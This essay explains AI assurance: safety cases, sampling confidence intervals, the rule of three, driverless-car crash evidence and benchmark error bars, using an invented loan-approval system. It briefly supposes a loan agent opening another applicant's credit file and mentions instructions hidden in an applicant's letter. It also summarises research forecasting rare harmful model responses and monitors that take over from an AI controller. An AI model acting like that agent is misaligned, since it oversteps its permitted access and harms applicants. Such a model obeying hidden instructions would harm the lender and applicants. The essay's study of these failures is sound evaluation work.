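# Live testing and benchmarks as evidence for AI assurance, and their limits

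## What must a test show before it counts as assurance?

AI assurance gives people good reason to rely on an AI system or to avoid it. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, or a regulator deciding whether to permit it, usually didn't build the tool and can't inspect how it works. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. For AI, that something is whether the system deserves trust. Communication belongs in the definition because a developer can measure a system for years without giving anyone outside the firm a reason to trust it.

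Tests supply much of the evidence for assurance. A test result is only a record of what one system did on certain occasions, and most of the difficulty lies in inferring from that record how the system will behave in future.

### Where the practice comes from, and who wants it

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five features of an assurance engagement. The first is that it involves three parties, namely someone who prepares the information, someone who relies on it, and a practitioner who gives a conclusion about it. The other four are appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria for judging it, evidence that the practitioner gathers against those criteria, and a written conclusion. When a practitioner carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the facts without an opinion, accountants call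 the work "agreed-upon procedures". A table of AI test scores with no view on whether anyone should rely on the system is closer to agreed-upon procedures than to assurance.

The form of the argument comes from safety engineering, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, traces its history to serious accidents, beginning with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in the 1950s. Industries already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes, which an operator could follow without having to explain why the plant as a whole was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people on 6 July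 1988. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first of the resulting inquiry's 106 recommendations was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

Software followed in 1997, when a revised British defence standard became the first to explicitly require a software safety case, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the consultancy Adelard. "Assurance case" is the broader term, since the claim may concern accuracy or fairness as well as safety. The second edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering*, published in December 2025, sets out the international vocabulary for assurance cases. Its essential concepts are the claims in an assurance case and the argument and evidence that support them.

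Demand for AI assurance now comes from buyers, regulators and armed forces. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, including outside assessors, and describes the quality of what they sell as unclear. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, runs a programme for testing AI live. The European Union's AI Act (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*) classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main duties on these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in service by then comes under those duties only if its design later changes significantly.

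### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Suppose a lender receives applications for personal loans (the lender, its system and all its figures are invented). Each applicant fills in a form and writes a letter, perhaps to explain a gap in employment or an old missed payment. An AI system reads both and recommends approval or refusal to a loan officer, who makes the decision. The lender's head of credit must decide whether to use the system.

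Testing is running the system on past applications and recording its recommendations. Evaluation is judging that record against a standard, such as a maximum share of wrong recommendations. Assurance is the justified confidence, or justified lack of it, that the head of credit ends up with. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions and adds the decision to put a system into service, which it calls the determination to field. The authority that makes this decision weighs the evaluation alongside need, cost and schedule. The head of credit could therefore accept every finding about the system and still reject it because it costs too much.

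The vocabulary is not settled. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses "testing" and "evaluation" in two ways. In the first, testing covers the whole system, including its infrastructure, and evaluation covers the model inside it. In the second, testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it and assurance provides confidence. The second usage seems better, because results about a whole system need interpreting as much as results about a model.

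The term "audit" causes similar confusion. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat an audit as a check on outcomes, mostly after release and somewhat punitive. They describe assurance as also examining the process that produced the outcomes, continuing throughout the system's life and aiming to improve it. For an accountant, however, the yearly audit of a company's accounts is the most obvious example of an assurance engagement. Kim and colleagues partly reconcile the two usages by counting audits as one major element of assurance. But their emphasis on improvement has a drawback, because an assessor who helps to fix a system has some stake in finding that the fix worked. They favour assessors from outside the development team for a related reason, to limit conflicts of interest.

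False assurance, as ICAEW calls it, is unjustified confidence that can mislead decision-makers. Fraud or simple misunderstanding can cause it. Readers of company reports often assume that the auditor has checked the whole annual report as thoroughly as the financial statements, but the auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on the rest. The lender would make the same kind of mistake if it treated a supplier's test results for a language model as an assessment of its own loan system.

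### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement of what must hold for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is the set of observations that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, in particular why test results should support a statement about the system in service.

Richard and colleagues describe what happens when one part is missing. A claim without evidence produces confidence with no basis, as a brochure calling the loan system "highly accurate" would. If the lender collects evidence without a claim, it gets a dashboard of forty measurements and no way to tell which of them should stop the launch. Richard and colleagues worry most about a claim and evidence with no sound argument connecting them, because the result looks finished. The lender has a target and a test result that meets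 it, but nobody has asked whether the test resembled the work the system will do.

A claim also has to be narrow enough to check. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding whether and how to deploy AI agents, calls for each assurance requirement to state the claim, the test method, the pass criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, has a similar list and adds the changes that should prompt retesting. For the lender, one claim might be written as follows.

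- Claim: version 1.0 of the system, handling personal-loan applications that people write in English and send through the lender's website, makes a wrong recommendation in at most 5% of cases. A recommendation is wrong if it differs from the decision that two senior underwriters reach together under the lender's written policy.
- Evidence: the lender draws 2,000 applications at random from the past twelve months. The underwriters decide each one without seeing the system's answer. The system disagrees with them on 60.
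- Assumption: next year's applications will resemble last year's closely enough for the share of wrong recommendations to carry over.

The lender had to choose a standard for what counted as "wrong". It used its underwriters' judgement, which covers both approvals and refusals, because applicants who are refused a loan never have the chance to repay it. However, any mistake the underwriters habitually make becomes part of the standard, and a system that shares their mistake will score well.

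The assumption is the easiest part to leave unwritten. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists it among the things to ask about in any assurance case, along with the claim, the evidence for it and what remains outside its scope. The lender's 5% claim leaves a good deal outside its scope. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a computer replica of British airspace, arranges a case as a tree, with an overall goal claim at the top and narrower property claims beneath it. The lender's goal claim would be that the system is fit to advise loan officers, and the 5% claim is only one property below that. Others would concern equal treatment of different groups of applicants, or whether officers notice bad recommendations. Several branches can also depend on the same support. If the same two underwriters set the standard for every test, an error of theirs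 affects all the results, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence.

### The model, the system and four kinds of evidence

The claim above is about a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with an architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, models are also essential components of systems but not systems on their own. In their review of research, laws and standards, Sun and colleagues found 43 definitions of "model" and 83 of "system".

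The boundary between model and system has mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application named AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the behaviour. A change to the system can also leave a problem in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may already have been embedded in the model.

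In the lender's case, the model is a general-purpose language model from a supplier. The system also contains the instructions that set out the lending policy, the software that reads the form, a rule that sends unclear letters to a person, and the loan officer's screen. Richard and colleagues go further than Sun and colleagues and count the operators and their organisation as part of the deployed system. Their wider boundary is the right one for assurance, since a loan officer may catch the system's errors or may accept them. Because the system includes more than the model, results about the model alone are not enough for assurance. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can support an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them, and that evaluating the model cannot determine whether either use is justified.

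Tests and measurements differ in how closely they match a system's actual use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models or systems, such as a public set of finance questions with an answer key. A context-specific test uses the tasks, users, rules and risks of one intended use, usually before release, as in the test on the lender's 2,000 past applications. A live test runs the system in its real setting for a limited period, on real applications, with measures the lender has planned beforehand and safeguards against harm. Monitoring continues the measurement after release. A benchmark score costs little to produce and is easy to compare, but using it to support a claim about the lender's applicants takes the most additional reasoning. A live test requires less, but it exposes real people to the system's mistakes.

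### Failure rates, samples and confidence intervals

The lender examined a sample of 2,000 recommendations and found 60 wrong, a failure rate of 3%. The claim, however, is about the failure rate across all the applications the system will handle, which nobody can observe in advance. Another random sample of 2,000 from the same year might have produced 52 errors, or 67.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for chance in which applications were sampled. The lender calculates it from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 60 errors in 2,000 applications, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%. All of it is below the 5% limit, so a lucky sample is an unlikely explanation for the good result. If the lender had tested only 200 applications and found 6 errors, the failure rate would still have been 3%, but the interval would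 have run from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The head of credit could not have ruled out a true rate above the limit.

For a large sample, the distance from the observed rate to either end of the interval is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the failure rate and n the number of cases. With p = 0.03 and n = 2,000 this comes to 0.0075, or three-quarters of a percentage point. (The formula is unreliable when failures are few, so the intervals above come from a refinement known as Wilson's method.) Because n sits under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, and with two senior underwriters deciding every case the cost mounts quickly.

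The single figure can also hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose that 240 of the 2,000 applicants were self-employed and that 48 of the 60 errors fell on them. Their failure rate would be 20%, against 0.7% for everybody else, and the claim as written would still hold. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. The remedy is to add a claim about self-employed applicants and include enough of them in the sample to support it.

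The interval also doesn't account for the assumption that the tested applications resemble those the system will handle in service. It measures only the chance variation in a random draw from last year's applications. If staff had left out hard-to-read letters, or if the lender starts advertising to students next spring, the true failure rate in service could be well above 3.8%. Testing another 2,000 of last year's applications in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting for either problem.

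## Why can an AI system not be tested on everything?

The lender tested 2,000 of the applications its system might ever receive. If it could test every possible application, it wouldn't need samples or confidence intervals. It can't, because there are too many possible inputs, the same input can produce different outputs, people often disagree about which outputs are right, and both the system and the world change after the test. Faster computers help only with the first two problems, and fall far short of solving them.

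### Too many inputs, and more than one output for each

If the lender's form has ten fields and each field can take ten values, there are ten billion (10^10) possible forms. A computer that processed a thousand a second would get through them in about four months, but an underwriter who spent five minutes judging each result would need about 95,000 years without a break.

The system cannot even be run on every possible letter from an applicant. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts just 20 tokens long, or about a sentence, is 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no applicant would send. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^20 texts. Running the system on all of them would take the same computer about three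 billion years, and real letters are hundreds of tokens long.

Ordinary software also accepts more inputs than anyone can try, but its testers can partly get around this by reading the code. If a payroll program applies one rule to every salary above a threshold, they can test a few of those salaries instead of all of them. A trained model contains no written rule of this kind. Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks warn in their testing strategy, *AI Assurance* (2026), that small changes in wording can produce qualitatively different outputs. Testing a model on a letter about "redundancy" therefore does not reliably show how it will handle one about "being let go".

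Testing each letter once is not enough either, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. The system may recommend approval on Monday and refusal on Tuesday for the same application. If the probability of a wrong recommendation for a particular letter is 1 in 20, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time, and the lender would need to run that letter 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

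Agents (systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a message) multiply the possibilities again. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of twelve steps has about 244 million possible sequences for a single application, even before counting the different replies it might get from databases and people. Badagi and colleagues point out that an agent can also reach a correct final answer by an incorrect path. A loan agent might approve a creditworthy applicant after opening somebody else's credit file, and a test that checked only recommendations would record a success.

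### No agreed answer and no fixed target

A tester needs a source of right answers, which software engineers call an oracle. Arithmetic is the oracle for a calculator, and two senior underwriters are the oracle for the lender's recommendations, but many tasks have nothing so definite. If the system also drafts the explanation sent to a refused applicant, many different explanations would be acceptable, and somebody has to judge whether each draft is accurate and clear. Using more computing power to generate more outputs does not help, because outputs are not evidence until somebody has judged them.

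Disagreement among judges also limits how small a failure rate the lender can meaningfully claim. If two competent underwriters working separately would differ on 4% of applications, a claim that the system errs on under 1% depends on whose opinion counts as correct. A larger sample would make the figure more precise, but it would still depend on that choice.

Even a complete and undisputed test would show only how the system behaved on the day it was tested. Badagi and colleagues note that companies supplying models over the internet can update them without the customer's knowledge, so a system can behave differently even though the lender has changed nothing. They argue from experience and do not measure how often this happens. Applicants change too. In a recession, for example, many more letters will explain a lost job. The lender therefore has to retest as the system or its cases change.

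### What a clean run of tests can show

The lender can only test a sample of applications, so it needs to know how much a perfect result would prove. Suppose the system's worst possible failure is disclosing one applicant's details to another, and the lender wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications. It runs n tests and sees no disclosures.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of each other, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high rate. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

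(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 2,000 clean tests, the lender can claim a failure rate below about 0.15%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean tests (29,956 by the exact formula). At five minutes a case, those tests would take each of the two underwriters 2,500 hours.

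The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the lender's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests, but it doesn't show that the system is unacceptable. The lender should therefore expect to need many more tests than the minimum.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the lender got its 30,000 tests by rewording each of 300 real letters a hundred times. If failures depend on a letter's subject and hardly on its wording, the lender effectively has closer to 300 tests than 30,000. The bound would then be about 1% instead of 0.01%.

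Like the confidence interval, the formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If staff left out scanned letters when testing, and these make up 2% of real applications, the true failure rate could be 2%, or 200 times the supposed limit, despite 30,000 clean tests. Finally, p applies to only one version of the system. If the lender repairs a fault and releases version 1.1, the tests of version 1.0 are evidence about the new version only if there is reason to think the repair changed nothing else.

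### From aircraft software to driverless cars

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He was writing about ordinary programs, and one could reply that a program need not be free of bugs if tests can show that failures are rare enough. Two papers in 1993 examined this argument for software on which lives depend.

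Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the failure rates required of aircraft control systems, around one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes three billion hours of failure-free operation. That is more than 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once. They also considered whether engineers could avoid such long tests by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote. The combined failure rate can be calculated from the versions' individual rates only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do is as hard as the original problem.

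Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They found that somebody with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate, after watching it run for some period without failing, should give it about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. A thousand hours without failure are therefore fair evidence about the next thousand hours, but very poor evidence about the next million.

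In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do at least as well, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Any death would raise that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

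Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without one might be enough to assess those risks. But they concluded that test-driving could not provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that accurate measurement might therefore have to wait until a great many of the cars were on the roads.

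Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a taxi service in several American cities. It publishes its crash record beside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
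| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The percentages in the first row imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small count, chance can't plausibly account for the gap, since the 95% interval for a count of three extends only to about nine. But at the human death rate from *Driving to Safety*, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the minimum. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant comparison.

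Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the data others need to reproduce them. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and the cities get little snow. It also pools many software releases, so it is good evidence about Waymo's driving over the years but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Other companies do not publish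 their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that test-driving could not supply enough miles before release, because Waymo accumulated most of its miles by running a public service. Waymo bases its decision to release new software on a safety case and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. Driverless cars are also easier to assess from live use than most AI systems. A serious crash is hard to miss, whereas a wrongly refused loan may never be noticed. American regulators also require companies to report serious crashes, and there is a known human crash rate for comparison.

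### Choosing cases to stand for the rest

Software testers have long divided inputs into classes and tested a few members of each. If the lender sorts each of its ten fields into three classes, such as low, middling and high income, the ten billion forms shrink to 59,049 combinations. The method assumes that the system treats all members of a class alike. A tester can check this in written code by reading the rules, but has to guess where the boundaries lie in a trained model, which may respond to something the classes don't capture, such as spelling mistakes in the letter. Classes still help testers avoid leaving out some kind of applicant altogether, but a correct result for one applicant doesn't guarantee correct results for the rest of the class.

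Testers can cut the number further with pairwise testing, in which they choose forms so that every pair of values from two different fields appears together at least once. The lender's form has 4,500 such pairs, and each completed form contains 45 of them, so testers need at least 100 forms. In practice, fewer than 200 are enough, compared with ten billion possible forms. But pairwise testing assumes that one or two factors are enough to trigger a failure. It may miss a fault that appears only for self-employed applicants with a recent move and an old missed payment, because that fault involves three factors. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 forms.

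Free text is harder to test this way, because testers must list the factors before they can combine them, and a letter has no fixed list of factors. Random variation also weakens the method. If a pair of values causes a wrong recommendation on one run in 20, testing that pair once will probably miss the error.

Some researchers have measured how thoroughly a set of tests covers a model by the share of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of a research seminar on vehicles, drones and robots that use large AI models. The participants thought that neural coverage, model accuracy and the diversity of test inputs provide limited evidence about whether the whole system is safe. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but it makes sense for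 neural coverage because activating a neuron in a test doesn't show that the system would do the right thing whenever that neuron is active.

### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. Where it works, it removes the need to test each of those inputs. The lender could prove, for instance, that the software around its model never releases money without a loan officer's approval, whatever the applicant writes or the model recommends.

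The proof must assume that the specification captures what people want and that the mathematical description matches the real system and its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues see severe difficulties in applying the method directly to large models, because of the models' size and because nobody can write the specification. The lack of a specification seems to me the more lasting problem.

 However cheap proofs become, they can't supply a formal statement of what counts as a fair reading of somebody's letter.

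Zheng and colleagues therefore propose verifying the parts around the model rather than the model itself. In their design for vehicles and robots, a monitor watches the AI controller and hands over to a simpler, verified controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet include results from a working system. The approach also protects only against failures that someone has specified in the monitor. The lender's proof about loan officers, for example, would still hold if the model recommended refusing every self-employed applicant.

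### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

By the rule of three, 900 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 300, which is not enough to tell whether a failure will occur in the next 90,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same 900 inputs. It measures each input's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to that input with the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass an ordinary test, which records only the pass, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

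The forecast depends on the largest of these probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of inputs that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, these points should lie near a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line to a fraction of 1 in 90,000 gives the score to expect from the worst of 90,000 inputs.

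To test this, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with what the larger sets contained. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it gives much more information about the risk than a test that finds no failures.

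The same work shows how small risks add up. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

The method assumes that the inputs in service come from the same source as those in the test, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas widely used models handle billions of requests a day. They did not study changes in the kind of request, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model. For the lender, the forecast might show that last year's letters came close to causing a disclosure. If nobody hid instructions to the system in a letter last year, the forecast would not cover an applicant who does so later.

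### Searching for failures without fooling oneself

A skilled tester uses earlier results to choose new cases, rather than sampling at random. If the system misreads one letter about self-employment, the tester tries several more. This finds faults quickly but makes the usual statistics unreliable. A tester who runs a conventional significance test after each new case, and is free to stop at any point, will eventually get a significant result even if the system is sound.

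Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the system should be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with £1, picks a group that looks weak and bets that the system is right only 60% of the time there. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the system is right 90% of the time, these odds are fair and the auditor can expect no profit. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 5%, no matter how the auditor chooses cases or when they stop. Three wrong answers in the first five cases would turn £1 into about £28, which is enough to conclude that the system has a weak group.

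In their experiments, a weak group had to make up at least 5% of cases. An auditor who already knew where a simulated fault lay in a set of science questions could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor had no access to the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

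Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies that the system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists, and only in the limit of a large testing budget. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak group, because they seldom tested that group. The audit also doesn't estimate the overall failure rate, because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. The lender could use it to find out quickly that the system serves self-employed applicants badly. For the disclosure that happens once in 10,000 applications, far below the 5% that the experiments covered, the lender would still need the 30,000 tests or an argument that doesn't rest on testing.

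## What does a benchmark score show?

Suppose the supplier of the lender's language model advertises a score of 80% on a benchmark (also invented) of 500 questions about personal finance. The score's usefulness to the head of credit depends on how the benchmark was built and how much further reasoning it takes to get from the score to a decision.

### Building a benchmark

A benchmark is meant to measure a quality, such as financial reasoning. That phrase might mean calculating interest, spotting a misleading offer, or working out from a letter whether an applicant's income has recovered, and a model could be good at one and poor at another. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the broad concept from its precise definition, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. They argue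 that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether two conflicting scores come from a fault in one of the tests or from a disagreement about what "financial reasoning" means.

The authors then need to choose a sample of tasks. The 500 finance questions represent a much larger set that they could have asked, so the authors should describe that set and draw from it by a rule they can defend. Questions from a convenient source share its peculiarities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

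The scoring rule determines which answers count as right. The simplest rule compares each answer with a key, but a person or another model must judge free text. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine governments and the European Union, warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Strict format rules can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong, for example when a model gives the right monthly payment in a sentence but the scoring program accepts only a bare number.

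Benchmark designers must also fix the conditions of the run, including the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. These conditions can greatly affect the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models some worked examples and the newer study had not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the correlations are rough.

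The right test conditions depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should adjust the instructions until it performs well, while someone predicting how it will do in ordinary use should give it ordinary instructions. In either case, NAAIMES tells evaluators to adjust the instructions on one set of questions and report results from another. If the supplier tried twenty versions of the instructions on the same 500 questions and advertised the best result, part of the 80% would be luck.

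Finally, evaluators report the score, along with the number of questions, the model version, the settings and the uncertainty, so that others can repeat the run. NIST, the American standards agency, set out the whole process in draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators should record whether each benchmark measures the quality of interest directly or only as a proxy, and should not make claims beyond what the benchmark covers.

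The guidance is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) points out that such frameworks often do not specify what would make an evaluation valid for a particular claim. A developer could therefore follow a standard protocol carefully and still not know what the result is evidence for.

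### Comparing the score with something

A score of 80% means little without a baseline. If the right answer to 400 of the 500 finance questions is "approve", a program that always answers "approve" will also score 80%. If experienced loan officers score 97%, the model is well behind them, but if they score 75%, either the questions are very hard or the answer key has mistakes.

Readers need to know how researchers measured a human baseline, because an underwriter who rushes through 500 questions in an afternoon is a poor standard for any model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for researchers to report how many people took the test, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Few reports give such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret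 images and text, and found that only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, one gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

### How precise is 80%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the formula for the lender's 2,000 applications works here too. For 80% on 500 independent questions, the standard error (the square-root part of that formula) is

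√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%.

Related questions widen the interval because they amount to fewer independent tests, as with the lender's 300 reworded letters. Suppose a benchmark has five questions about each of 100 letters. If results for the same letter have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.73, and the interval becomes ±6.1 points. If the five answers were always all right or all wrong, the benchmark would in effect have only 100 questions, and the interval would be ±7.8 points.

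The size of the correction varies between benchmarks. Miller calculated it for Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, that ask several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the simple one on DROP, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H.

Now suppose that a rival model scores 76% on the same 500 questions. If the lender treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.6 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to +9. The rival might be just as good. But both models answered the same questions, and most of the questions that are hard for one will be hard for the other. The lender can remove this shared variation by comparing the models question by question:

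| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 360 | 40 |
| **First model wrong** | 20 | 80 |

The models did equally well on 440 questions, so the difference between their scores comes from the other 60. The first model did better on 40 of these and the second on 20. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error to 1.5 points and narrows the interval to about +1 to +7, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the first model's lead. The lender can do this calculation only if the suppliers publish their results for each question. Otherwise, it has to accept the wider interval.

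Running the benchmark several times also narrows the interval, because it averages out the variation in a model's answers to the same question. It doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking every question twice makes the interval about 18% narrower than asking once, and no number of repeats can make it more than about 42% narrower. Counting four runs of 500 questions as 2,000 independent results would wrongly halve the interval.

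Whether the choice of questions counts as uncertainty depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduced the report AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The ±3.5 points above apply to generalised accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower, so two models can differ significantly on the 500 questions even when there isn't enough evidence that they differ on the broader set. The lender cares about the broader set, so it needs the wider interval.

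NIST also tried a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical technique that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. With data from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data. The technique can also show whether a model tends to get the same result each time it tries a given question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their results were more consistent on the table problems.

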